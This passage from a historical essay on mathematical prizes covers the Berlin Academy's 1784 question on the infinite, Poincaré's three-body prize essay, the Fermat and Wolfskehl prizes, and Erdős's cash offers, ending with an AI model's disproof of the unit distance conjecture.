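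| Ratios of zeros | Euler, 1755 | *h* is exactly zero, but the ratio still has a value | Zero divided by zero could be anything |
| Limits | Newton; d'Alembert, 1754 | *2x* is the value the ratio approaches | D'Alembert gave only a sketch and one example |
| Power series | Lagrange, 1772 | *2x* is what multiplies *h* when *(x + h)²* is written out | It assumes that every function can be written out in powers of *h* |

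### The question and the jury's verdict

Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who directed the Berlin Academy's mathematical class, inspired the 1784 question and almost certainly wrote it, according to Biacino (2024) in *Il problema dell’infinito e l’Exposition élémentaire des principes des calculs supérieurs*. The Academy offered 50 ducats for a clear and precise theory of what mathematicians called the infinite. The announcement stated that an infinite magnitude was a contradiction in terms, as mathematicians themselves admitted. Entrants had to explain how so many true theorems had followed from a contradictory assumption. They also had to replace the infinite with a principle that was "sure, clear, in a word truly mathematical" and did not make research too difficult or too long.

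The question about infinity was a more useful brief than the one about metaphysics. Lagrange could not say what the principle would be, but he listed properties it must have, and a judge could check at least some of them. Banning cumbersome methods was especially shrewd because it excluded the ancient Greeks' method of exhaustion, which mathematicians already knew was rigorous. Archimedes had used it to find areas by trapping a curved figure between polygons, but each new problem needed its own laborious proof.

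The judges reported in 1786 that they had received many entries. The most any Berlin contest drew that century was 42, for a 1780 question about whether it is useful to deceive the people. None of the entries on infinity satisfied the jury, which Lagrange headed. The judges complained that no entrant had explained how true theorems came from a contradictory assumption, and that the essays lacked clarity, simplicity and above all rigour. Most entrants had also failed to see that the principle should cover algebra and geometry as well as calculus. The Academy still paid the prize to Simon L'Huilier, a Genevan working in Poland as tutor to a prince's son. According to Domingues, the judges described his essay as the least unsatisfactory entry rather than the best. This was in effect a partial award, although the Academy had not planned one.

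### L'Huilier's limits

L'Huilier proposed to remove the infinite from mathematics and use limits instead. He defined the limit of a variable quantity as a constant that the variable always stays below, or always stays above, but can approach to within any chosen amount. In the example of *x²*, if *h* is positive, the ratio *2x + h* is always greater than *2x*, but a small enough *h* brings it within any chosen distance of *2x*. So *2x* is the limit, and *h* never has to be zero.

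One of his examples applies the same idea to areas by dividing the region under a curve that rises from zero into strips of equal width. Each strip has one rectangle that just fits beneath the curve and another that just covers it. The total area of the covering rectangles exceeds that of the inner ones by exactly the area of the largest rectangle, and narrower strips make this difference as small as one likes. For the curve *y = x²* between 0 and 1, ten strips put the area between 0.285 and 0.385, and a hundred put it between 0.328 and 0.338. The true area, one third, is the only number that stays between the two totals however narrow the strips become.

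L'Huilier worked carefully and, unlike most contemporaries who invoked limits, used his definition to prove theorems. But he defined limits separately for quantities and for ratios, and each definition had two versions, one for approach from below and one for approach from above. His proofs therefore split into cases and became the sort of long-winded reasoning that the Academy had wanted to avoid. The definition was also too narrow. The running totals of 1 − ½ + ¼ − ⅛ + … are 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, and they approach two thirds from alternate sides. Because they are neither always above nor always below two thirds, it does not count as their limit under the 1786 definition. L'Huilier later noticed the problem and added a definition for alternating ratios to the expanded Latin edition of 1795.

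On the available evidence, the contest contributed little to the idea underlying L'Huilier's essay. He described the essay as a development of ideas that d'Alembert had only sketched, and he took his definitions from a short work by the Scottish mathematician Robert Simson, published in 1776. Biacino adds that a geometry textbook L'Huilier had written for a Polish school reform, which had won a separate competition, already contained a section on limits. He might well have extended the approach to calculus without the contest, but it gave him a reason to do so by 1786 and an academy to publish the result. Biacino still considers the book the most significant moment in the development of the limit concept before Cauchy, because L'Huilier used limits throughout calculus instead of in a single example.

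### Carnot's two errors

Lazare Carnot, a military engineer who later became a leader of revolutionary France, entered the same contest and lost. *Lazare Carnot savant* (Gillispie, 1971) reproduces his 1785 manuscript. Carnot took up Berkeley's mocking suggestion that calculus gives correct answers because its users make two mistakes that cancel.

The tangent to the curve *y = x²* shows how two errors can cancel. The first error is to treat the curve as a series of tiny straight segments, so that the tangent at one point passes through the next, a horizontal distance *h* away. This gives a slope of *2x + h*, which is too large by *h*. The second error is to drop *h* as negligible, which cancels the first and leaves the exact slope, *2x*. Carnot's general argument concerned what he called imperfect equations, whose two sides differ by an amount that can be made as small as one likes. He reasoned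 that if all the arbitrary small quantities disappear during a calculation, no error can remain, because any difference left between the two sides would be fixed and could not be made smaller.

This is hard to reconcile with the jury's complaint that nobody had explained how true results came from a false assumption, since Carnot had offered such an explanation. Lagrange himself had held around 1760 that the errors cancelled. The judges may have thought that Carnot had illustrated the cancellation without proving that it always occurs. Lagrange wrote in 1797 that a general proof would perhaps be difficult, which implies that he did not think Carnot had found one.

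The essay received an honourable mention and little other notice until Carnot revised it as a book in 1797. The book went through several editions and translations and was much more widely read than L'Huilier's. Historians disagree about its merits. MacTutor's *Reflections on the metaphysical principles of the Infinitesimal Calculus* presents it as an excellent survey of existing ideas but no major step forward. The same page quotes Jacques Harthong, who believed that Carnot had a true axiomatic approach that could have served as well as the one mathematicians eventually adopted. Carnot also made a good point against limits. He argued that the gap between a quantity and its limit is just what people meant by an infinitely small quantity, so anyone who can define one can define the other.

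### From the contest to Lagrange and Cauchy

Lagrange published his own foundation for calculus in 1797, and neither of the contest's best-known essays supplied it. The full title of his *Théorie des fonctions analytiques* promised to do without infinitely small quantities and limits alike. He returned instead to the power series he had proposed in 1772. Every function, he believed, could be written as

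*f(x + h) = f(x) + ph + qh² + rh³ + …*

and the rate of change was simply *p*, the multiplier of *h*. Another mathematician, L. F. A. Arbogast, had developed this proposal in a memoir of 1789 that Lagrange admired. What finally prompted the book was a job: in 1795 Lagrange began teaching calculus at the new École Polytechnique in Paris.

Some historians have inferred from the 1784 question that Lagrange had lost confidence in his power series method. He may instead have regarded the question as a separate matter, because his method avoided the infinite and the Academy had asked for an account of it. The method failed because some functions have no such series, and for others the series adds up to the wrong value.

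Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who also taught at the École Polytechnique, gave the answer that mathematicians accepted. In his *Cours d'analyse* of 1821 he called a fixed value the limit of a variable if the variable's successive values approach it indefinitely and end up differing from it by as little as one wishes. In words this is hardly more precise than d'Alembert's version. The advance lay in how Cauchy used it in proofs, where he translated it into inequalities. In a second book, in 1823, he applied it to rates of change. For any margin of error *ε*, however small, there must be a distance *δ* such that whenever *h* is smaller than *δ* in size, and not zero,

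*f′(x) − ε < (f(x + h) − f(x)) / h < f′(x) + ε*

For *x²* the middle term is *2x + h*, so choosing *δ = ε* is enough. Berkeley's dilemma disappears because *h* is never zero and is never discarded. The claim that the rate of change is *2x* is shorthand for all the inequalities together. Cauchy also made infinitely small quantities respectable by defining them as variables whose limit is zero.

This nearly meets the conditions of 1784. It replaces the infinite with a clear mathematical principle, explains why the old reasoning worked, and keeps the methods of calculation short. The Berlin judges were therefore right that they had not received a solution, and they would have had to wait about 37 years for one.

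In Grabiner (1978), in *The Origins of Cauchy’s Theory of the Derivative*, the central inequality has a clear ancestry. Euler had observed that when *h* is very small, the first term of a power series outweighs all the rest together. Lagrange derived from this that

*f(x + h) = f(x) + hf′(x) + hV*

where *V* can be made smaller than any given amount by making *h* small enough. For *x²*, *V* is just *h*. Lagrange thought of this as a consequence of his power series, and he used it to prove theorems about rates of change. Cauchy kept the inequality and many of the proofs, but made the inequality the definition. He knew the source well: Lagrange's 1797 book was one of four he took to his first engineering job. A paper that André-Marie Ampère published in 1806 was a further link between them.

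L'Huilier's influence was weaker and took a different route. Sylvestre-François Lacroix popularised the limit approach in a textbook of 1802, and Grabiner credits L'Huilier and Lacroix with removing the requirement that a variable approach its limit from one side only. Cauchy's definition has no such requirement. According to the Mathematical Association of America, L'Huilier was also the first to write "lim" for a limit, an abbreviation that Cauchy helped to make standard.

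| What Cauchy used | Where it came from | Connection with the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Inequalities for rates of change | Euler, Lagrange, Ampère | None known |
| Techniques for bounding errors | D'Alembert's and Lagrange's work on approximation | None |
| Limits approached from either side | L'Huilier's 1795 edition, Lacroix | Indirect |
| The abbreviation "lim" | L'Huilier's 1786 essay | Direct |

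The contest may still have made the problem respectable. Grabiner argues that Lagrange clearly helped to revive interest in it, citing the contest and the two books that grew out of it. She also lists Berkeley's attack, a feeling among leading mathematicians that the existing methods were running out of new results, and above all the need to teach, though none of these causes was sufficient alone. Lecturers have to explain the basic terms to students, and both Lagrange and Cauchy developed their books on the foundations of calculus from lectures at the École Polytechnique. Teaching fits the dates better than the contest does. L'Huilier's book sold poorly, Carnot's did not appear for another 11 years, and Lagrange had been worrying about the foundations since he taught at a military academy in Turin, decades before he set the question.

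Carnot's essay is more likely than Lagrange's or L'Huilier's work to owe its existence to the prize. Lagrange had a theory before the contest and L'Huilier had most of his, but Carnot was an army officer who had published nothing on the subject and wrote his essay because the Academy asked. Without the contest, he would probably have had no essay to revise in 1797. His essay gave readers a popular guide to the competing methods, while the inequalities that answered Berkeley reached Cauchy through Lagrange and Ampère.

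## King Oscar II's prize and Poincaré's work on the three-body problem

A century after the Berlin Academy awarded its prize to L'Huilier for the least unsatisfactory entry, another mathematical jury chose an entry that had not answered the question, this time with enthusiasm. Oscar II, King of Sweden and Norway, who had studied mathematics at Uppsala, sponsored the contest to mark his sixtieth birthday on 21 January 1889. Gösta Mittag-Leffler, a professor in Stockholm and the founder of the journal *Acta Mathematica*, organised it. In mid-1885 he announced a prize of a gold medal and 2,500 crowns, a little over a third of his own annual salary. Entrants had until 1 June 1888 and, as at Berlin, were to identify themselves only by a motto.

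### The judges and their four questions

Mittag-Leffler first planned a jury of five from different countries. His colleague Sofia Kovalevskaya warned him that four famous mathematicians would never agree on the merits of an essay, and that all of them would refuse to serve once they learned who the others were. Barrow-Green (1993), in *Poincare and the Three Body Problem*, traces the negotiations through the organisers' letters. The final jury consisted of Mittag-Leffler and two of his former teachers, Karl Weierstrass in Berlin and Charles Hermite in Paris.

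The king wanted a single, specific question. Hermite objected that mathematicians worked in so many branches of analysis that one topic would keep out good entrants and original ideas. But if the judges left the subject completely open, they might have to choose between equally good essays on unrelated topics. They compromised by setting four questions and also letting entrants choose their own subject.

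1. Find a series that gives the positions of any number of bodies moving under gravity.
2. Work out explicitly certain functions whose existence the German mathematician Lazarus Fuchs had proved.
3. Study the functions defined by a broad class of differential equations, continuing work by Charles Briot and Jean-Claude Bouquet.
4. Find the algebraic relations between certain "Fuchsian functions", which the young French mathematician Henri Poincaré had recently introduced.

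Weierstrass proposed the first three and Hermite the fourth. Hermite later admitted that he had written his with Poincaré in mind.

Leopold Kronecker, Weierstrass's rival in Berlin, was angry at being left off the jury. He accused Mittag-Leffler of using the contest to advertise his journal, and claimed to have proved that nobody could obtain the results the fourth question required. In 1888 he publicly attacked the first question. In it, Weierstrass had written that the mathematician Lejeune Dirichlet, shortly before his death, told a friend he had found a method for solving the equations of mechanics and had used it to prove the solar system stable. Kronecker, who was the friend, said Dirichlet had mentioned the proof and the method on separate occasions. The judges decided to wait until the contest was over to reply, and Kronecker died in 1891 before they did.

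### The first question

Newton's law gives the acceleration of each body from the positions of all the others:

*d²**r**ᵢ/dt² = Σ G mⱼ (**r**ⱼ − **r**ᵢ) / |**r**ⱼ − **r**ᵢ|³*

Here ***r**ᵢ* is the position of body *i*, *mⱼ* is the mass of body *j*, *G* is the gravitational constant, and the sum runs over all the other bodies. The solutions for two bodies are simple curves such as ellipses, but nobody had a general solution for three or more. Entrants were to assume that no two bodies ever collide, and to express each position as a series in known functions of time that converges uniformly over any period. This means that for any period and any margin of error, some fixed number of terms must give the positions to within that margin throughout the period. Weierstrass later explained that he meant any finite period.

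An older approach was to look for conserved quantities, such as energy, which stay the same throughout the motion. Three bodies have 18 unknowns, three coordinates of position and three of velocity for each body, and mathematicians knew ten independent conserved quantities. In 1887 Heinrich Bruns proved that there are no others of the simplest, algebraic kind, but his proof did not rule out a solution in the form of a series.

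Although the first question seems unlike a conceptual problem because it states exactly what a solution must do, its criterion did not capture what Weierstrass wanted. Henkel (2001), in *Sur la solution de Sundman du problème des trois corps*, quotes an 1883 letter in which Weierstrass noted that Poincaré had already derived convergent series for the positions, assuming no collisions. Weierstrass thought this easy to see but unhelpful, because the series did not reveal whether collisions would occur and their form did not suit the motion. He therefore knew of something close to a literal answer two years before the announcement and did not consider it good enough. He hoped for a method that would explain how planets move and settle whether the solar system is stable. *Some insights from total collapse* (2008) describes a crisis in celestial mechanics at the end of the nineteenth century over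 what should count as a genuine solution of the three-body problem.

### Why Poincaré won without a solution

Twelve entries arrived on time. Five addressed the first question, one addressed the third, and six addressed topics the entrants chose themselves. Historians have identified only four of the entrants, all teachers at French institutions. A thirteenth entry, from a Londoner named Cyrus Legg, arrived too late. It claimed to trisect an angle with ruler and compass, which mathematicians had known for half a century to be impossible.

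Poincaré, who chose the first question, forgot the sealed envelope and sent a signed letter instead. The judges would have recognised his handwriting anyway. His entry dealt mostly with a simplified case, the restricted three-body problem, in which two large bodies circle each other and a third, too light to affect them, moves in the same plane. An asteroid moving under the pull of the Sun and Jupiter is roughly such a case. He did not produce the required series even for this case. He studied what kinds of motion were possible, first periodic orbits, which repeat exactly, and then orbits that gradually approach a periodic one. He also claimed to have proved that the restricted system was stable.

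The announcement offered the prize to the "best memoir" on one of the subjects, so the judges did not strictly need a complete solution, but its fallback clauses, for a different problem in mechanics or a subject of the entrant's own, did require one. Weierstrass acknowledged that Poincaré had not fully answered the question, but thought publishing the work would "inaugurate a new era in the history of celestial mechanics", according to Rågstedt's *From Order to Chaos*. The king approved the award on 20 January 1889. Paul Appell, who had written on a subject of his own, received an honourable mention and a medal.

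The judges reached their verdict well before they understood the essay. Mittag-Leffler favoured Poincaré within about a month of the deadline. Hermite admitted that if he had to write the official report, it would only repeat what Poincaré told him. Mittag-Leffler broke the contest's anonymity rules by asking Poincaré for explanations, and Poincaré replied with notes that added 93 pages. Weierstrass disapproved, since German custom was to publish a prize essay exactly as submitted. After weeks of work he still had not mastered the essay, and he never finished his report.

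The astronomer Hugo Gyldén then complained that he had already published Poincaré's main results. Poincaré replied that astronomers and mathematicians meant different things by convergence, which Weierstrass had made his criterion. Astronomers were satisfied if the first few terms of a series gave accurate predictions, even if adding more terms eventually made the predictions worse. Mathematicians could not accept such a series as a solution.

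### The error and the withdrawn edition

Edvard Phragmén, who was editing the essay for *Acta Mathematica*, found some passages obscure, and in July 1889 Mittag-Leffler passed Phragmén's queries on to Poincaré. While dealing with them, Poincaré discovered a serious error in a different part of the essay. On 30 November he telegraphed Mittag-Leffler to stop the printing. His proof of stability was wrong, and he asked whether the remaining results still deserved the prize.

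The printers had already finished the edition, and copies had gone to mathematicians and astronomers in several countries. Mittag-Leffler recalled the copies without explaining why and destroyed the edition. Only two copies are known to survive. Mittag-Leffler played down the problem to Weierstrass, who learned from rumours in Berlin how serious it was. Poincaré paid for the wasted printing at Mittag-Leffler's request. Henkel gives the bill as 3,585 crowns and 63 öre, about 1,086 crowns more than the prize money. Poincaré sent a heavily revised version in January 1890, and the journal published it at the end of that year.

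### Homoclinic orbits

A frictionless pendulum on a stiff rod helps to explain the mistake. If the pendulum is exactly upright and at rest, it stays there, but the slightest push makes it fall. It can also drift away from the top extremely slowly, swing through a full circle and creep back towards the top, taking infinitely long to arrive. Such a motion, which leaves an unstable state in the distant past and returns to the same state in the distant future, is called a homoclinic orbit. Every motion of this pendulum that leaves the top also returns to it. These motions form a boundary between swinging back and forth and going round and round, which the pendulum cannot cross.

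Poincaré had assumed that a similar boundary existed in the restricted three-body problem, with an unstable periodic orbit in place of the upright pendulum. The light body's position and velocity take two numbers each, and a conserved quantity reduces the four to three, so he could treat the body's state as a point moving through a three-dimensional space. To simplify the picture, he recorded only where the point crossed a chosen surface. A periodic orbit then appears as a single point, *P*, with two curves running through it. States on the incoming curve approach *P* as time runs forwards, and states on the outgoing curve approach it as time runs backwards. In the prize-winning version, Poincaré assumed that the two curves joined smoothly into a closed loop that no orbit could cross.

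In fact the curves can cross. The state at a crossing lies on both curves, so it came from *P* and will return to *P*, which makes its orbit homoclinic. Each time this orbit meets the surface, its state again lies on both curves, so one crossing implies infinitely many, and they crowd together near *P*. The motion also preserves a kind of area on the surface. As the crossings get closer together, the loops between them become narrower, so they must become longer to enclose the same area. The long loops fold back across one another and create more crossings. Mathematicians call the result a homoclinic tangle.

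Two almost identical states can lie in different folds of the tangle and have very different futures. If an error of one millionth doubled each time the orbit returned to the surface, it would grow to about one after 20 returns. Newton's law still determines the motion exactly, but nobody can know the starting state precisely enough to predict the motion far ahead. Scientists now call this chaos, and according to Barrow-Green, Poincaré's account is arguably its first mathematical description.

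Poincaré did not draw the tangle or mention it among his main results. Few contemporaries understood it, and chaos became widely studied only after the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published an article on it in 1963. In his introduction, Poincaré thanked Phragmén for helping him find an important error but, at Mittag-Leffler's request, did not describe it. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) gives Phragmén some of the credit for the discovery of chaos.

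### Sundman and Wang answer the question as written

Poincaré believed that a full solution of the three-body problem would require new kinds of functions. Karl Sundman, an astronomer in Helsinki, found one without them. He published the main results in 1907 and 1909, but they received little notice. He then published a full account in *Acta Mathematica* in 1912.

Sundman started from a theorem of the 1890s by Paul Painlevé, which implies that with three bodies, only collisions can prevent a series from working. A collision of all three is possible only if the system's total angular momentum, a measure of its overall rotation, is zero. Sundman excluded that case. To deal with collisions between two bodies, he replaced the time *t* with a variable *ω*:

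*dt = (1 − e^(−r₀/ℓ)) (1 − e^(−r₁/ℓ)) (1 − e^(−r₂/ℓ)) dω*

The three distances between the bodies are *r₀*, *r₁* and *r₂*, and *ℓ* is a constant. When two bodies are close together, one factor is nearly zero, so a large change in *ω* covers very little time. In effect the variable shows the collision in slow motion, and the series can continue through it. Sundman then compressed the whole infinite range of *ω* into the interval between −1 and 1 by setting

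*τ = tanh(πω/4B)*

where *B* is another constant. The positions and the time are then sums of powers of *τ* that converge for every moment, past and future. This last step resembles the method that Poincaré and Weierstrass had discussed in 1883.

The compression also makes the series useless for calculation because it puts nearly all future times extremely close to *τ* = 1, where powers of *τ* shrink very slowly. When *ω* is 10 times *B*, it takes about 23 million multiplications by *τ* to reach one thousandth, and when *ω* is 20 times *B*, it takes about 150 trillion. By one estimate, computing the Moon's position to the accuracy astronomers need would take about 10⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ terms. The series also does not show what the orbits look like in general or whether they are stable.

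In *The global solution of the N-body problem* (1990), Qiudong Wang extended Sundman's result to more than three bodies, and to three bodies with zero angular momentum. Together, Sundman and Wang met Weierstrass's criterion about a century after he wrote it. *An Old Galactic Result* (2014), a theoretical computer science blog post, calls Sundman's solution a cautionary tale because people still consider the three-body problem open.

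The French Academy of Sciences gave Sundman a prize in 1913 and doubled the usual amount, and later mathematicians used his treatment of collisions to study how three-body systems behave in the long run. But astronomers' existing divergent series were more practical than his convergent one. Convergence was an attractive criterion for success because it was easy to state and possible to prove, but it was a poor guide to whether a solution would be useful.

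### How much credit the prize deserves

If the judges had insisted on the series, as the sponsors of the later Millennium Prizes insist on a complete solution, they would have had no winner in 1889. They were free to reward progress instead, and this led to a much better choice than following the written criterion would have. They were partly lucky, since they had accepted a false proof of stability and the essay they judged did not contain the tangle. But they also admired Poincaré's methods and his work on periodic orbits, and both survived the correction.

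The case is weaker evidence of how a jury would treat an unknown entrant. The judges knew the essay was Poincaré's, considered him brilliant, and gave him months to explain it. They might have been less patient with a stranger whose essay was equally hard to follow.

Poincaré was already working on the subject before the prize was announced. He had been publishing on the geometry of differential equations since the early 1880s and had written about periodic orbits of three bodies. He was also a regular contributor to *Acta Mathematica*, so he might well have published similar work there without a contest.

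The prize probably had more effect on how thoroughly Poincaré explained his results. Hermite remarked that when colleagues asked Poincaré to clarify his papers, he usually told them only that "it is so". For the contest he wrote the 93 pages of notes, because Mittag-Leffler wanted the king to receive as complete a version as possible. The notes included full proofs of two of the results that first made the essay known: that the series astronomers used generally diverge, and that the restricted problem has no further conserved quantities within a broad class.

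## The Fermat prizes and Erdős's cash offers

In 1857 the Paris Academy of Sciences gave its prize for Fermat's last theorem to the German mathematician Ernst Kummer, although he had not proved the theorem and, unlike Poincaré, had not entered the contest he won.

In the 1630s, Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that he had a wonderful proof that *xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2, but no room for it. According to Strick's life of Kummer, Fermat proved only the case *n* = 4. After that, mathematicians needed to consider only odd prime exponents. A solution for *n* = 15, for example, would also give one for *n* = 3, because *x¹⁵* is the cube of *x⁵*.

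### Kummer's ideal numbers

For an odd prime *p*, the left side of Fermat's equation splits into *p* factors:

*xᵖ + yᵖ = (x + y)(x + ζy)(x + ζ²y) … (x + ζᵖ⁻¹y)*

Here *ζ* is a complex number, other than 1, whose *p*-th power is 1. The product has to equal *zᵖ*. If the factors have no prime in common, and numbers built from *ζ* break into primes in only one way, as whole numbers do, then each factor must itself be a *p*-th power, apart from a multiplier that divides 1. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé told the Paris Academy that this severe restriction led to a proof. Kummer wrote to Paris that these numbers sometimes factorise in more than one way.

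The first prime for which they fail is 23, where the numbers are unwieldy. The same thing happens more visibly among numbers of the form *a + b√−5*, with *a* and *b* whole:

*6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5)*

None of these four factors splits further. If we define the size of *a + b√−5* as *a² + 5b²*, the size of a product is the product of the sizes. The four factors have sizes 4, 9, 6 and 6, so a smaller factor of any of them would have size 2 or 3, but *a² + 5b²* is never 2 or 3. The two factorisations of 6 are therefore really different.

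Kummer supposed that such numbers split further, into "ideal" factors outside the number system. Here 2 = *P*², 3 = *QR*, 1 + √−5 = *PQ* and 1 − √−5 = *PR*, so both factorisations of 6 become *P²QR*. He could work with these factors because he could say exactly which numbers each one divides. For example, *P* divides *a + b√−5* when *a* and *b* are both even or both odd. Kummer compared ideal numbers to fluorine, which chemists of his day knew only from its compounds. He used ideal numbers to prove Fermat's theorem for a large class of exponents, the "regular" primes, which include every odd prime below 100 except 37, 59 and 67.

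The biography of Kummer on BookOfProofs presents ideal numbers as a repair to failed proofs of Fermat's theorem. Varma, in *Kummer, Regular Primes, and Fermat's Last Theorem*, attributes them instead to Kummer's search for higher reciprocity laws. For two odd primes *p* and *q*, the basic law relates whether some square leaves the same remainder as *p* when divided by *q* to whether some square leaves the same remainder as *q* when divided by *p*. Kummer wanted similar laws for cubes and higher powers, and considered them far more important than Fermat's theorem. Varma's account fits better with what Kummer had been reading. *Jacobi and Kummer's Ideal Numbers* traces some of his techniques to Carl Jacobi's 1836–37 lectures, which used numbers of this kind to derive reciprocity laws.

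The Academy had offered 3,000 francs for a proof in 1850 and extended the deadline when nobody produced one. Its committee then found no entry worthy of the prize and proposed giving it to Kummer instead. He had published his theory of ideal numbers by 1847, so the contest cannot have prompted it. The theory was an excellent choice, since Richard Dedekind later turned ideal numbers into one of the basic concepts of algebra. But the judges had an easier task than a jury reading new essays, because specialists had been able to examine the theory for ten years.

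### 100,000 marks and 621 wrong proofs

Paul Wolfskehl, a doctor from Darmstadt, took up mathematics after multiple sclerosis ended his medical career, and attended Kummer's lectures in Berlin. He left 100,000 marks for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Royal Society of Sciences in Göttingen opened the contest in June 1908 with a notice, *Prix Wolfskehl* (1908). Its rules were designed to leave most of the work to people outside Göttingen.

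The Society would consider only proofs published in a periodical or as a book on sale in shops, and it asked authors for five printed copies. It would wait at least two years after publication before paying, so that mathematicians in Germany and abroad could say whether the proof was correct. If the theorem was not true for all exponents, an entrant could still win by following Kummer and settling exactly which ones it held for.

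People sent manuscripts anyway, 621 in the first year by the usual count. Edmund Landau, a number theorist at Göttingen, had cards printed stating that the first mistake was on page __, line __, and gave them to students to fill in. F. Schlichting, who answered the letters in the 1970s, described most of the senders as people with a technical education and a failed career, working with little more than school mathematics. One sent the first half of a proof and asked for 1,000 marks in advance for the second. The Society's secretary returned obvious nonsense at once and passed whatever looked like mathematics to an assistant.

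These people had badly overestimated *p*, their chance of winning in the entrant's inequality. The mistake was easy to make because anyone can understand the statement of Fermat's theorem, but few can see why the obvious approaches fail. Offering a large prize for a problem with a simple statement therefore created more work for the judges, even though the success criterion was as clear as any in mathematics. By Schlichting's time the letters had fallen to three or four a month, and the prize was worth little more than 10,000 Deutschmarks. The lower value may have reduced the number of letters, though the novelty had also worn off.

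Göttingen used the interest on the Wolfskehl prize fund to invite visiting lecturers, including Poincaré in 1909 and Albert Einstein in 1915. These lectures probably did more for mathematics and physics than the contest did in the same years. Inflation destroyed most of the fund after the First World War.

### What the prize had to do with Wiles

Andrew Wiles, a British mathematician at Princeton, announced a proof in June 1993. A referee found a gap that summer, and Wiles repaired it in September 1994 with help from his former student Richard Taylor. The proof appeared in 1995. On 27 June 1997, after the required two-year wait, Göttingen paid him about 75,000 Deutschmarks, or less than $50,000.

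Wiles has said in interviews that he found the problem in a library book at the age of ten, and was captivated by a question he could understand but nobody had solved. As a professional he put it aside because the known methods seemed exhausted. In 1986 he learned that Ken Ribet had connected it with elliptic curves, the subject Wiles specialised in. Ribet had proved that any solution to Fermat's equation would produce an elliptic curve that violated a well-known conjecture. Wiles set out to prove enough of the conjecture to rule out such a curve, and worked on it for seven years, mostly in secret. He describes this as a childhood dream that had become respectable mathematics, and does not mention money as a motive.

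According to a passage quoted on the web page *Wolfskehl Prize*, the story of the prize first drew the young Wiles to Fermat's Last Theorem. The prize certainly made the theorem more famous, and fame helps a problem get into library books. But by the time Wiles began serious work, the prize was worth a small fraction of its original value, and Ribet's theorem is enough to explain why he started when he did.

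### Erdős's price list

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who wrote more than 1,500 papers, took almost the opposite approach. He posed thousands of problems in lectures, letters and articles, and for some of them he offered between $10 and several thousand dollars of his own money. The problems mostly came from number theory and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. He usually announced them to people who already worked in these fields and knew how hard a problem was likely to be if Erdős offered $500 for it. Some winners framed his cheques instead of cashing them.

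Erdős paid Endre Szemerédi $1,000 in 1974, according to Tech in Japan's *Mathematics for money*, for proving a conjecture about arithmetic progressions, which are evenly spaced numbers such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. Szemerédi showed that any set containing at least some fixed share of the whole numbers, even one in a million, must contain progressions of every finite length.

The proof led to a great deal of theory. One of its tools grew into Szemerédi's regularity lemma, which shows that any large network can be divided into a limited number of groups so that the links between most pairs of groups look random. Hillel Furstenberg reproved the theorem in 1977 using dynamical systems, and Timothy Gowers found a proof with much better numerical bounds in 2001. Ben Green and Terence Tao then used Szemerédi's theorem to prove that the prime numbers contain progressions of every length. Szemerédi received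 the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2012.

Erdős conjectured that a set of positive integers contains arithmetic progressions of every length whenever the reciprocals of its members add up to infinity, as those of the primes do, and he offered $5,000 for a proof. According to the website Erdős Problems, he thought this was the "only way to approach" the question of whether the primes contain such progressions, but Green and Tao answered it without using the conjecture.

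Erdős offered $10,000 for a proof that some gaps between consecutive primes exceed, by any chosen factor, the length given by a formula Robert Rankin published in 1938. James Maynard proved this in 2014, and Green, Tao, Kevin Ford and Sergei Konyagin proved it independently that year by another method. The four-author proof relied on earlier work on progressions of primes, so work on a $1,000 problem from the 1970s contributed to it.

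It is doubtful that the money brought any of this about. *Prizes and open problems*, a web page of similar offers in geometry, says there is no proof that anybody solved a problem because of Erdős's inducements, though he certainly amused his audiences. His offers probably worked best as advice on what to attempt, from somebody whose judgement the field trusted, and they continued to serve that purpose after he died in 1996. Quanta Magazine's *Cash for Math* (2017) reported that people had claimed only a handful of the prizes in the two decades since his death. The Combinatorics Foundation's *Erdős Problems* promises to honour any reward that he documented in a publication.

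### The unit distance conjecture

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, launched the Erdős Problems website in 2023 to track which questions were still open. AI companies soon treated it as a benchmark. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. In 1982 Erdős had offered $300 for a proof or disproof, and around 1995 he raised the sum to $500, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*.

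The question is how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. If neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart, each point away from the edge has 12 others at distance one, which gives about 6*n* pairs. Those 12 points are either five steps away along a row or column, or three steps along one and four along the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Finer grids give still more pairs, but the total grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, so that for any *ε* above zero, the number of pairs would stay below *n*¹⁺ᵋ once *n* was large enough.

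Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, set out a simplified version of the model's argument. A grid point corresponds to a complex number *a + bi*. The model replaced these with larger number systems, in which each number has *f* coordinates and each coordinate is a point in the plane. It found many numbers whose every coordinate has length 1. Adding one of them to another number moves each of its coordinates by exactly one unit, so keeping a single coordinate produces a flat pattern full of unit distances. The pattern has at most *Aᶠ* points and at least ½(*AB*)*ᶠ* pairs, where *A* and *B* are fixed and greater than 1. As *f* grows, the number of pairs is therefore at least about

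*n^(1 + log B / log A)*

and the exponent stays above 1, which contradicts the conjecture. The improvement in the simplified proof was tiny, with an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, another of the paper's nine contributors, found a version that raises it to 1.014.

To show that enough of these numbers exist, the proof must limit the class number, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails in a number system. Kummer's definition of regular primes uses the same quantity. The other ingredients were also familiar to number theorists, but most experts had believed the conjecture. A column from the Mathematical Association of America attributes the model's success to assuming that Erdős was wrong and working hard with known methods until one gave a counterexample. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation".

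### Money as a measure of difficulty

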